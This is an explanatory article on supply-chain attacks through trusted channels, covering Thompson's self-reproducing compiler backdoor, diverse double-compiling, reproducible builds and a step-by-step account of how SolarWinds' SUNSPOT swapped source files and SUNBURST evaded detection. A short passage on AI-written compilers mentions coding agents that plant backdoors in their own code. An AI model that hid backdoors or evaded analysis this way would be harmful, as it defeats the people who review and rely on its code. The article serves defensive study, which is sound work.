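# Supply-chain attacks through trusted channels: SolarWinds, xz Utils, the "trusting trust" compiler and AI pipelines

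## Threat models and the parts of a system they take for granted

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target obtains from others, such as software, updates, tools, data or models. The attacker does not have to get past the target's defences, because the target brings the harmful item inside during routine work, for instance by installing an update or adding a software library to a project. Two well-known cases involved a backdoor, a hidden function that gives an attacker access or control. One was discovered in 2020 in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, and the other in 2024 in xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Developers of AI systems face the same kind of attack, since they too download code, training data and finished models from people they do not know.

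These attacks travel through trusted channels. A trusted channel is a route by which people accept code, data or models because of where they come from, without examining the content when it arrives. Nearly all computing depends on such channels. Hardly anyone reads the machine code of an operating-system update before installing it, and few organisations could. Security engineers therefore have to decide which parts of a system to examine and which to rely on. If they record that decision, they do so in a threat model.

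### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a statement of which assets its authors want to protect, from which attackers, against which routes of attack, and what they assume to be safe. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, covers the first three in its definition of a threat as an "adverse action performed by a threat agent on an asset". One of the standard's examples is a skilled hacker, working for pay with ordinary equipment, who remotely copies confidential files from a company's network. The files are the asset, the hacker is the attacker, and remote access to the network is the route.

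Assumptions, by contrast, describe conditions around the product, for example that the administrators' consoles stand in a restricted area or that users do not write down their passwords. Evaluators take these statements as true, and under the standard they are "not tested in any way". This can also happen with third-party software. If the evidence needed to evaluate a component is unavailable, evaluators count it as part of the product's surroundings and record an assumption that it works as intended. But the standard does not let anyone assume that the product itself behaves well, and evaluators are supposed to notice unrealistic assumptions. The quoted wording comes from the 2022 edition; a newer one, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026.

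In practice, people watch for threats but rarely check their assumptions. A company that lists password theft as a threat will probably log failed logins and investigate the unusual ones. If the same company assumes that its compiler is sound, it keeps no log of what the compiler does, so the assumption can become false without anyone noticing.

Some methods have analysts take parts of a system for granted. STRIDE is a common checklist of six kinds of threat, from spoofing to elevation of privilege, which analysts apply to each element in a diagram of the system. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared it with an extended version called eSTRIDE, in which analysts also write their assumptions into the diagram. They then skip threats to any element that they assume an existing mechanism protects. This saves a good deal of work, but it leaves those elements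 out of the rest of the analysis.

Practitioners know about the problem. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists "We assume our open-source dependencies don't have malicious code" as an example of a security assumption, and tells teams to validate such assumptions and consider what happens if they are wrong. The *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, also includes a list of assumptions to check or challenge later. Assumptions have to be written down before anyone can review them, but practice seems to lag behind the advice. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) observe that analysts in practice leave their assumptions implicit.

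Taking parts of a system for granted is not in itself negligent. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises writers of Internet standards, treats ruling some threats out of scope as one of the two purposes of a threat model. Its model of the Internet gives the attacker almost complete control of the network between two computers, but assumes that nobody has compromised the computers themselves. It makes this assumption partly because defending a conversation when the attacker controls one end is "extraordinarily difficult". In a later Internet draft, Arkko argues that a threat model limited to communications is becoming outdated.

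The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a work in progress from the web standards body W3C, has a category for "dependency threats", which arise from technology that a specification relies on but does not control. It also advises authors to be selective about which threats they include. For example, someone could tamper with a smartphone chip at the factory, but listing that threat in a standard for styling web pages would achieve little. It belongs in a separate threat model for hardware. This advice is reasonable for any one author, but the threat can be missed if every author follows it and nobody writes the separate model, or if the people who rely on the chip never read that model.

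### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the system's security. Unlike in everyday speech, the word doesn't imply that the component deserves to be relied on. A component is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it behaves as required. The owner of an office building trusts the locksmith who cuts the keys, in the sense that the building's security depends on the locksmith, even if the locksmith misuses a spare copy. Similarly, thousands of companies may trust a compiler that none of them has examined.

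This usage developed in work on military computers. G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, wrote a specification of a "trusted computing base" in 1979. The US Department of Defense (1985) made the idea central to its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. The trusted computing base is "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the security policy, meaning the rules on who may read or change what. Designers should keep it as simple as its functions allow, and build it so that everything outside "need not be trusted to maintain protection". Even if a word processor outside the base were full of errors or malicious, the base would still stop it from opening files that its user has no clearance to read.

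The size of the base matters because people have to examine it. The more code it contains, the harder it is to be confident that it enforces the policy in all circumstances. Testing cannot fully make up for this, the Department added, because no test of something as complex as a computer system can be exhaustive.

The definition covers mechanisms *within* a computer system. A supplier's compiler and build server are outside the customer's computer, but their failure can break its security, so they are trusted components too. The Orange Book touched on this by requiring, from class B2 upwards, that the manual for administrators describe how to generate a new trusted computing base securely from source code. But it was written with a fairly self-contained system in mind, whereas the security of an ordinary laptop today can depend on the email account of a volunteer programmer the owner has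 never heard of.

Engineers mark *trust boundaries* on a system diagram, often as dashed red lines. Microsoft defines them as lines between areas with different levels of trust, such as the public Internet and a private network. Requests that cross a boundary often need authentication (checking who is asking) and authorisation (checking what they may do), and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted. An online shop, for instance, should check every form that a visitor submits. A software update crosses the same boundary, but the receiving computer mostly checks its origin and runs the update if the origin is right.

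Once inside, the code has the permissions of the program that loads it. The Department of Defense described this danger in 1985, when it defined a Trojan horse as a program with a useful function and additional hidden functions that exploit "the legitimate authorizations of the invoking process".

### From source code to the user's machine

A hypothetical small company sells a backup program. A developer changes the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and submits the change to a shared repository. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes and publish releases, reads and accepts it. The program also uses *dependencies*, software by other people that it needs to compress and encrypt files.

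For each release, a build server fetches the source code and its dependencies and runs a compiler to translate the code into machine code. The server packs the result into an installer, and a signing system adds the company's digital signature. The company puts the signed file on its update server. Customers' computers download the file, verify the signature and install the program. The program may well have permission to read every file on the disk, because a backup program needs it.

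Two cryptographic tools protect the later part of this path. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A customer can compute the hash of a download and compare it with the one on the company's website. This detects damage and some tampering, but an attacker who controls the website can replace both the file and the hash.

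A digital signature deals with that weakness. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and hands out a matching public key. To sign a file, the publisher's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can verify that the signature fits both the file and the key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key, so an attacker who takes over the website can replace the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement.

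Rescorla and Korver write that the receiver of an authenticated message learns who sent it and that the data is what the sender "meant to send". With software, a company may not have meant to send what it signed, because the signing system will sign whatever file reaches it. If an intruder altered the backup program on the build server an hour before signing, the company will sign the altered version and every customer's computer will accept it. A signature shows who approved a file, but it is no evidence that the file is harmless.

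The other links in the path have their own checks, with their own presuppositions:

| Link | What defenders check | What the check presupposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | A maintainer reads each change | The maintainer is honest and attentive, and sees everything that enters the build |
| Dependencies | Name, version and hash match the developer's list | The listed version was harmless to begin with |
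| Compiler | The compiled program passes its tests | The compiler adds nothing that the tests would miss |
| Build server | Only authorised staff can log in | No intruder is using their accounts or is already inside |
| Signature | It fits the file and the publisher's public key | Only the publisher can use the private key, and the file was sound before signing |
| Update server | The server proves its identity over an encrypted connection | The publisher put a sound file there |
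| User's machine | The signature is valid | Every earlier link held |

Most of these checks assume that earlier steps were sound, so a late check cannot repair an early corruption. An attacker who gets in early also benefits from the later steps, which add genuine credentials to the altered file. Reading the source code more carefully does not always help, since a corrupted compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. Some publishers now add a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source, process and build system produced a file. This extends the check back to the build, but it still verifies only the file's origin.

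### How dependencies pass trust along

The developers of the backup program may have chosen only a handful of dependencies, but those packages have dependencies of their own, and so on. Programmers call the indirect ones *transitive* dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), a comparison of ten package ecosystems, gives the example of a project that declares eight packages and receives more than 100 others with them. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages for the Python programming language. On average, a package had 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, although the second figure counts repeated packages each time they appear. Developers who add one package therefore rely on the people who wrote many others, most of whom they never chose.

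An illustrative calculation shows how the risk adds up. Suppose that a program has 1,000 dependencies, that each has a 0.01% chance of compromise in a given year, and that the compromises are independent of one another. Any one dependency then has a 0.9999 chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that all of them do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which gives:

P(at least one compromise) = 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

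A risk of one in 10,000 for each package becomes a risk of nearly one in ten for the program. The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A yearly chance of 0.001% per package gives a result of about 1%, and a chance of 0.1% gives about 63%.

The assumption of independence is certainly wrong, because many packages rely on the same people and tools. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) studied npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. It found that malicious code in a single package may affect thousands of others, and that one maintainer's compromised account may have "a huge negative impact". Shared tools create similar links. The most common package in the dependency structures that *PyPitfall* examined was setuptools, which developers use to prepare Python software for distribution. It appeared more than 7.3 million times.

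When packages share maintainers, compromises are less likely, but each one affects more packages. Suppose that 100 people maintain the 1,000 packages, ten each, and that an attacker can compromise a package only by taking over its maintainer's account. If each account has a 0.01% yearly chance of takeover, the risk to any single package is the same as before. The chance of at least one compromise falls to 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, but every compromise now affects ten packages at once, which would practically never happen in a single year if the packages were independent. If all 1,000 packages depended on one tool, and only that tool could fail, the chance would fall to 0.01%, but a failure would affect every package.

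So the 9.5% may overstate how often something goes wrong and badly understate the damage when it does. It could also understate how often something goes wrong, because a package with five maintainers who can each publish alone has five accounts to protect, and a shared tool may add a new route of attack to the existing ones. Concentration does help defenders in one way, since careful review of a few heavily used packages protects a great many programs. *Small World with High Risks* concluded that trusted maintainers and a process for vetting the code of selected packages could significantly reduce the risk in npm.

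## The compiler: a backdoor that leaves no trace in the source code

Source code shows what a program does only if the compiler translates it faithfully. Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, described how an attacker could exploit this in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They were reviewing Multics, an operating system for large shared computers, for places to hide *trap doors*, their term for backdoors.

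If an intruder alters a compiled program but not its source code, the alteration disappears the next time someone compiles the program. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's Multics contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system as a defence against such tampering.

The 1974 review described a way around recompiling. Most of the protected core of Multics was written in the programming language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler to add a trap door whenever it compiled part of the core. The altered compiler could also add the same alteration to every new copy of itself, so the trap door would survive "even when the compiler is recompiled". Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as simpler trap doors, which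 they priced at under $4,000. They added that a foreign agent would readily pay several hundred times as much.

They also tested whether an ordinary trap door could reach customers through the supplier. They planted one in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. The report contained a hint about it, but nobody found the trap door until about a year after publication, when an odd error came up during an audit at General Motors.

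Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the compiler trap door and built one. He described it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He could no longer trace the source of the idea and credited an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later confirmed that the document was their review and sent him a copy.

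### Thompson's three steps

The lecture starts with a student puzzle: write a program that prints its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a *quine*. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line example in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores a template of the program in `s`, with a gap, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The second half fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which is the whole line again. Thompson needed two properties of quines: another program can easily write one, and a quine can carry any amount of extra code and reproduce it along with itself.

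Thompson's second step shows how a compiler can retain a fact that has been removed from its source. In C, programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. Suppose they want to add support for `\v` to a C compiler that is itself written in C. They can't define it as `'\v'`, because their existing compiler would reject that, so they write the number 11, compile the source and install the result. Now they can replace the 11 in the source with `'\v'`, because the new compiler accepts it and fills in the number. From then on, each compiler passes the 11 to its successor, although the number no longer appears in that part of the source. He called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

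In the third step, the compiler "learns" a backdoor in the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the C compiler:

1. When the compiler processes `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it adds code that accepts a secret password for any account.
2. When the compiler processes its own source, it adds both pieces of code to the new compiler, using the quine technique to reproduce them.

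Thompson compiled this altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler. He could then delete the additions from the source. Anyone who read the source of `login` or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but recompiling them with the installed compiler would reinsert both backdoors.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He used the compiler as his example, but said that an assembler, a program loader or processor microcode would have worked as well, and that the backdoor would be harder to find at lower levels.

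### The original code

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that nobody had asked him for the code since the lecture. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, saw the recording that September and asked for it. The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox dates it to between June 1974 and June 1975, so it was at least eight years old when Thompson gave the lecture. Cox published it with annotations and ran it in a simulator of the Unix of that period.

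The backdoor is cruder than the lecture might suggest. It works on the text of the source, line by line, before the compiler analyses any of it. When it finds `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line with which `login` encrypts the password the user typed, it inserts a short check after it for the password "codenih". If the password matches, the inserted code adjusts the two values that `login` is about to compare so that they are equal.

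The backdoor identifies the compiler's own source by looking for three particular lines in order. The first is distinctive and confirms that this is the right file. After the second and third, the backdoor inserts calls to its own functions. At the end of the file, it prints a full copy of itself from a stored list of numbers, one for each character, which Thompson's script prepares. The compiler had an option to show the text at this intermediate stage, which would have exposed the insertions, so the backdoor does nothing when that option is on.

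Cox then compiled the compiler's source in several combinations:

| Compiler used | Source compiled | Size of the resulting compiler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Original | With the backdoor added | 12,918 bytes |
| Backdoored | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

The last row shows Thompson's point that the backdoor can survive a rebuild from clean source. Cox installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and could still log in as administrator with the password "codenih". He also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler, and it too survived such a rebuild.

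The backdoor made the compiler about 20% larger. A user could notice this by comparing it with a clean copy, but not by rebuilding it, because every rebuild produces the same larger file.

Thompson did release the backdoor once, within Bell Labs, where he worked. He arranged for the PWB group there to copy the compiler and watched to see whether anyone would find out. The group's `login` program eventually acquired the backdoor too. But this early version had a bug that added a stray byte to the stored copy at each generation, and the group noticed that their compiler grew whenever it compiled itself. They experimented until the self-copying stopped working, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson has said he isn't sure they ever realised what had been going on.

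So the group got rid of the backdoor because its author made a mistake. A more careful attacker could have caught it by checking that the compiler reproduces itself exactly, as the version Cox published does.

Another weakness of Thompson's technique is that the backdoor stops spreading if maintainers happen to rewrite a line it searches for. Wheeler (2009) warns defenders in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* not to rely on this, because an attacker can include many narrow search patterns and needs only some of them to keep working.

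### Attacks on real development tools

Criminals have attacked programmers' tools, though the best-known cases are simpler than Thompson's design. In a 2018 University of Oslo thesis, Skrimstad discusses two of them as evidence that attacks through compilers are a practical threat.

Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, infected installations of Delphi, a commercial programming tool. It replaced a standard library file that Delphi built into programs, so programs compiled afterwards carried the virus and could infect Delphi on other developers' computers when run there. Like Thompson's backdoor, Induc left the developer's own source code untouched and copied itself through compilation. But it did not alter the compiler, and it spread between machines inside finished programs, whereas Thompson's code passed from one version of a compiler to the next. Restoring a clean copy of the library file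 would have been enough to stop an infected installation from producing more infected programs.

XcodeGhost, found in 2015, added malicious code to apps but did not copy itself. The attackers persuaded developers to build their apps with a counterfeit version of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone and Mac apps. The developers then submitted the infected apps to the App Store under their own names. On his web page about compiler attacks, Wheeler cites an estimate by the security firm FireEye that more than 4,000 apps were affected, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. Developers could remove the malicious code by installing the genuine Xcode and rebuilding their apps. This would not have worked against Thompson's backdoor if the official copy had contained it.

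Other attackers have changed one line in a development environment so that it used a malicious library with a name similar to the real one. The SolarWinds attackers swapped a source file while the build was running. The closest match to Thompson's design is an anecdote that Wheeler quotes from the programmer Mike Stute. A former graduate student had apparently altered a university compiler so that it corrupted itself whenever it was recompiled and put a backdoor into the login program. The story may well be true, but it rests on one person's recollection.

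Cox suggests that attackers rarely use Thompson's method because they have far easier ways in. Most people run programs whose source code they have never seen, and developers routinely download code from strangers. Some compiler backdoors may also remain undiscovered, since they are meant to escape notice.

### Diverse double-compiling

For years, nobody had a good test for this kind of backdoor. Recompiling with the suspect compiler reproduces it, and switching to another compiler only means trusting that one instead. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested in a short post that one compiler could be used to check another. David A. Wheeler developed the idea into *diverse double-compiling*, a method that rebuilds a compiler using a second, independent compiler and compares the results.

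Suppose that a programmer has an executable copy of tcc, a small C compiler, together with its source code. According to the suppliers, they made the executable by compiling this source with tcc itself. The programmer also has GCC, a much larger C compiler from a different project. The test then runs as follows:

1. Use the suspect tcc to compile the tcc source, and check that the result is identical to the suspect tcc. This shows that the programmer has the right source and settings, but a backdoored compiler can pass it.
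2. Compile the tcc source with GCC. The result, stage 1, is a working tcc.
3. Compile the tcc source again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect tcc, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will look quite different from the suspect tcc, because GCC and tcc produce different machine code. But stage 1 and an honest tcc are two translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way, just as a program that prints 2+2 will print 4 whether it is compiled with GCC or tcc. In particular, they should produce the same output when they compile the tcc source.

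The argument is short in symbols. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling the source s with compiler X. An honest tcc, T, reproduces itself, so T = c(s, T). The first compiler in the test, c(s, GCC), behaves like T, so it can replace T inside the brackets:

c(s, c(s, GCC)) = c(s, T) = T

The first step cannot expose a backdoored compiler B, because B also reproduces itself (B = c(s, B)). But B is not used to make stage 1 or stage 2, so unless GCC happens to add the same backdoor, stage 2 is clean and differs from B. In Cox's reconstruction, the suspect compiler would be 12,918 bytes and stage 2 would be 10,724 bytes.

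Suppliers do not always compile a compiler with itself. If they used an older version, for example, the tester compiles that version's source with GCC and uses the result to compile the newer source.

Wheeler gives formal proofs of the method, and they depend on several premises:

- The compiler that the source describes is *deterministic*, meaning that it produces the same output whenever it gets the same input.
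- The tester has the exact source from which the suppliers say they made the suspect compiler, and of any older version involved.
- The second compiler handles that source correctly, including any unusual features of the language that it uses.
- Neither the second compiler nor the other tools in the test, including the operating system and the program that compares the files, contain anything malicious that would affect the result.

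Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", meaning that the tester has good reason to be confident in it for this one task. It may be slow, buggy or even malicious in other ways, as long as none of this affects the test.

Given these premises, a match proves that the executable corresponds to its source code, but not that the compiler is harmless, since a backdoor in plain view in the source would pass. Someone still has to read the source, but that is far easier than reading machine code. In a mild case, programmers discovered in 2016 that one version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. The test would miss such a feature if the supplier wrote it into the compiler's source, because the source and the executable would agree.

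A mismatch proves only that at least one premise is false. The suspect compiler may contain a backdoor, but the tester may also have used the wrong source version or different settings, or one of the compilers may have an innocent bug. Wheeler found that even the first step often failed in practice, because many organisations don't record everything they would need to repeat a build. He still applied the method to four compilers: tcc, GCC, a small Lisp compiler, and a deliberately corrupted version of that compiler.

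One objection comes from research on software reliability. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write the same program and found that the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Two compilers might therefore go wrong together more often than they would by chance. Wheeler replies that a self-copying backdoor takes deliberate and clever programming, so it is very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. The two compilers also have to agree on only one task, whereas Knight and Leveson tried a million test inputs. This seems right for accidents, but it doesn't rule out an attacker who has corrupted both compilers. That would be hard to do, because the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack, use several, or write one and keep it secret.

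### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling needs compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, a property that also helps people check ordinary programs. A *reproducible build* produces bit-for-bit identical files from the same source, tools and settings. Independent builders can check a published program by building it themselves and comparing the hashes. If an intruder had tampered with the publisher's build server, the hashes would differ.

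Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as recording the time, the user's name or the build directory. Cox found that the first two backdoored compilers built from Thompson's code differed by a few bytes because each contained the name of its own source file. One more round of compiling removed the difference.

Linux distributions, which are operating systems assembled from thousands of packages, have worked for years to remove such differences. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that in November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in Debian's Bookworm release for ordinary PC processors were reproducible, compared with 75.8% in Arch Linux. Neither distribution required its packages to be reproducible, so a package that failed the check could still reach users.

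Progress can also reverse. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) tracked NixOS, another distribution, up to April 2023. The share of reproducible packages in its smallest installation image stayed above 95% from May 2019. Among its Python packages, the share rose from 28% in December 2017 to 98% in April 2023, but dropped to 6% in June 2020. Among packages written in Haskell, it stayed at around 60%.

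These percentages measure how much of a distribution people *can* check, but in 2023 Cox thought practically nobody was comparing the programs they received with the source.

Reproducibility alone also does not protect against Thompson's attack. If a hundred people rebuild a program with the same backdoored compiler, they will all get the same backdoored file, and the hashes will match. They first have to obtain a compiler that they have good reason to trust.

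### Starting from a small seed

Developers who build a distribution from source need some working programs to start with, including a compiler. These programs are the distribution's *bootstrap seed*, and building everything else from them is called bootstrapping. The NixOS seed contains roughly twenty programs. The developers use them to compile new versions of the same tools, compile the tools again with those new versions, and eventually stop using the originals.

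*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single tampered program in this seed can corrupt the whole distribution, even if that program is not a compiler. The attack uses `strip`, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. NixOS runs `strip` by default at the end of each package build, including builds that produce a new copy of `strip`.

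The altered `strip` attaches extra code to the end of a program file and changes the file's starting address, so that the extra code runs first and then starts the original program. When it processes a newly built `strip`, it passes this code on. All the source code and build instructions stay clean. Unlike Thompson's version, the attack doesn't have to find particular lines in the source, so it keeps working when the source changes. The extra code does nothing visible during builds, so it causes no tests to fail. Outside builds it prints a harmless message, where a real attacker would do something worse.

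After replacing this one program, Malka and colleagues built a complete graphical NixOS installer without any failures, and almost every program in it contained the backdoor. A double-compiling test of the distribution's compiler could miss such an attack if the tester used the infected `strip` throughout, because `strip` would add the same code to both files being compared. Wheeler's premises therefore cover all the tools in the process as well as the second compiler.

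One response is to make the seed small enough to check by hand. The *bootstrappable builds* movement starts with such a program, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continues in stages until it has a full compiler. Projects such as stage0 and builder-hex0 work on the earliest stages. According to Wheeler, builder-hex0's developers can already build a simple operating-system kernel and a C compiler from a minimal starting program.

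GNU Mes, a small C compiler that the distribution GNU Guix uses near the start of its build, helped Guix halve the size of the precompiled programs it has to take on trust. Mes is also the first compiler outside Wheeler's own experiments to which developers are publicly known to have applied diverse double-compiling. They rebuilt it on three distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got an identical file each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because three of the tests used versions of the same compiler and the distributions shared many components.

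The developers of Go instead build each new version of the compiler with an earlier release. The compiler is now written in Go, but the chain of releases goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C, and anyone can repeat the builds from that point. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in compiled copies of the Go compiler. The argument depends on the C compiler at the start of the chain being free of backdoors, which people would have to check separately.

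### Compilers written by AI

A second compiler is most useful if it shares little with the first, and writing one used to take years. AI systems have made writing a compiler much cheaper. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 AI agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux kernel 6.9 for three types of processor.

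No one appears to have published a double-compiling test that uses this or another AI-written compiler as the second compiler, though it should be possible in principle. *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's documentation, lists tcc among the programs that the AI-written compiler compiles without outside tools and that then pass their test suites, so this compiler could replace GCC in the example above.

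It does make mistakes. In March 2026 Regehr (2026) discussed tests with randomly generated programs, in which it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. He judged it well beyond a student project but nowhere near GCC. These errors are less serious for double-compiling, because the second compiler has to handle only one piece of source code correctly. A mistake there would probably cause a mismatch and some wasted investigation, and it would be a strange coincidence if it reproduced a hidden backdoor exactly.

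Using such a compiler would bring two new components into the test, the Rust compiler that translates it and the AI model that wrote it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) already extends Thompson's attack to AI coding agents that modify themselves. To defeat a test of tcc, however, a corrupted model would have had to write a compiler that adds the same backdoor that is in the suspect copy, and to put the code for this into the 100,000 lines of source, where a reviewer could find it.

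## The build server: SolarWinds

An attacker can put a backdoor into a program by altering a source file on the build server just before the compiler reads it, then restoring the file afterwards. This doesn't require corrupting the compiler and leaves no trace in the stored source code. Intruders did this in 2020 at SolarWinds, a software company in Austin, Texas. They targeted Orion, a suite of tools that administrators use to monitor and manage the computers on their networks.

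SolarWinds claimed more than 300,000 customers across all its products, including over 425 of the 500 largest US companies, according to the news site Krebs on Security (2020). Orion brought in roughly 45% of the company's revenue. An Orion server is also useful to an attacker because it often holds passwords for the machines it manages.

Investigators named the attackers' two main programs SUNSPOT and SUNBURST. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build server and inserted SUNBURST, the backdoor that ran on customers' computers. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) records that the US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) in April 2021.

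### From the intrusion to the disclosure

SolarWinds never established exactly when or how the intruders got in. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* described evidence that the intruders had used stolen credentials to study the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. They were therefore inside by about January 2019. The company thought the intruders had most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another supplier's product, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee, for example with a phishing email.

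In October 2019 the attackers added code to Orion to test whether they could alter a build unnoticed, and SolarWinds sent it to customers in an ordinary update (Krebs on Security, 2021). Karger and Schell had planted a harmless trap door in Multics for much the same purpose in the 1970s.

The intruders began inserting the real backdoor on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds released affected versions of Orion between March and June. In June the intruders removed their malicious code from the company's systems, but the backdoor remained on the computers of customers who had installed those versions. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and the security company FireEye published its findings the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately and to treat every machine that Orion monitored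 as compromised.

### How SUNSPOT altered the build

SolarWinds hired the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool in detail. Its file had the name `taskhostsvc.exe`, which looks like part of Windows, and a scheduled task started it whenever the build server booted. It kept an encrypted log that resembled a log from VMware, another company's software. After giving itself permission to read other programs' memory, it worked as follows:

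1. Every second, it searched the list of running programs for `MsBuild.exe`, the Microsoft tool that runs builds. The interval had to be short because the swap had to happen before the compiler read the file.
2. When it found `MsBuild.exe`, it read that program's command line from memory and looked for the location of the Orion project. If SolarWinds was building something else, SUNSPOT left the build alone.
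3. It computed the hash of one Orion source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and compared it with a stored value. It also decrypted the attackers' version of the file and checked its hash.
4. If both hashes were right, it saved a copy of the original and put the attackers' version in its place, under the same name.
5. The compiler then read the altered file as part of the normal build.
6. Once `MsBuild.exe` had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the saved copy.

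The hash checks reduced the risk that SUNSPOT would break a build. If a developer had edited `InventoryManager.cs` since the attackers prepared their version, it might no longer have fitted the rest of Orion. The build could then have failed, and someone would have investigated. The attackers designed SUNSPOT to skip the build in that case, so a routine edit could stop the attack until they supplied an updated version, much as rewriting a particular line could stop Thompson's backdoor.

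They took similar care with the code they inserted. Compilers print warnings about doubtful code, and an unfamiliar warning might have alerted a developer. The attackers added instructions that turned these warnings off before their code and back on after it. They also wrapped the lines that started the backdoor in an error handler, so that a failure there would not crash Orion or produce an error message.

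The operators could stop SUNSPOT safely by creating a particular marker in the server's memory. SUNSPOT would then finish any swap in progress before exiting. Killing the program instead might have left an altered source file behind for a developer to find.

Like Thompson's backdoor, the attack left the stored source code clean and put the malicious code only into the compiled program. But SUNSPOT did not alter the compiler or copy itself into later versions of any software, so once it stopped running on the build server, new builds from the same source would be clean.

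### What SUNBURST did on customers' computers

The altered source file became part of `SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll`, a component that Orion loads in normal use. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that on 24 March 2020 SolarWinds signed the copy FireEye analysed. The attackers named their code `OrionImprovementBusinessLayer`, after the Orion Improvement Program, a SolarWinds feature that sends data to the company. Orion's own inventory-refresh routine started the backdoor in the background.

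At first the backdoor did almost nothing. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, list the conditions that had to hold before it would contact the attackers:

- At least 12 to 14 days had passed since the component was written to the disk. The program chose the exact delay at random.
- The computer belonged to an organisation's Windows network, and the network's name did not contain any of a list of strings such as "solarwinds", "swdev.local", "lab.brno" and "test".
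- No program or driver from a long list of security and analysis tools was running. If one was, the backdoor waited and tried again later.
- The computer could look up a SolarWinds address on the Internet.

Eckels and colleagues suspect that the excluded names belonged to SolarWinds' own networks. If so, the backdoor would have stayed inactive on the machines where the company's developers and testers were most likely to run it. For some security software, the backdoor instead changed a Windows setting so that the software would not start after the next reboot.

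The backdoor then used the domain name system (DNS), which translates Internet names into numerical addresses, to look up a long name ending in `avsvmcloud.com`, a domain the attackers controlled. The first part of the name contained an identifier for the computer and the encoded name of the victim's network. The attackers could therefore learn from the request alone which organisation had installed the update.

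The attackers sent back an address, and its range determined whether the backdoor kept waiting, became active or shut down permanently. For a victim they wanted to pursue, they also sent the name of a second server, which the backdoor contacted for commands. These could make it transfer files, start programs, change settings or reboot the machine. By assigning different servers to different victims, the attackers could limit what one victim's investigation would reveal about the rest.

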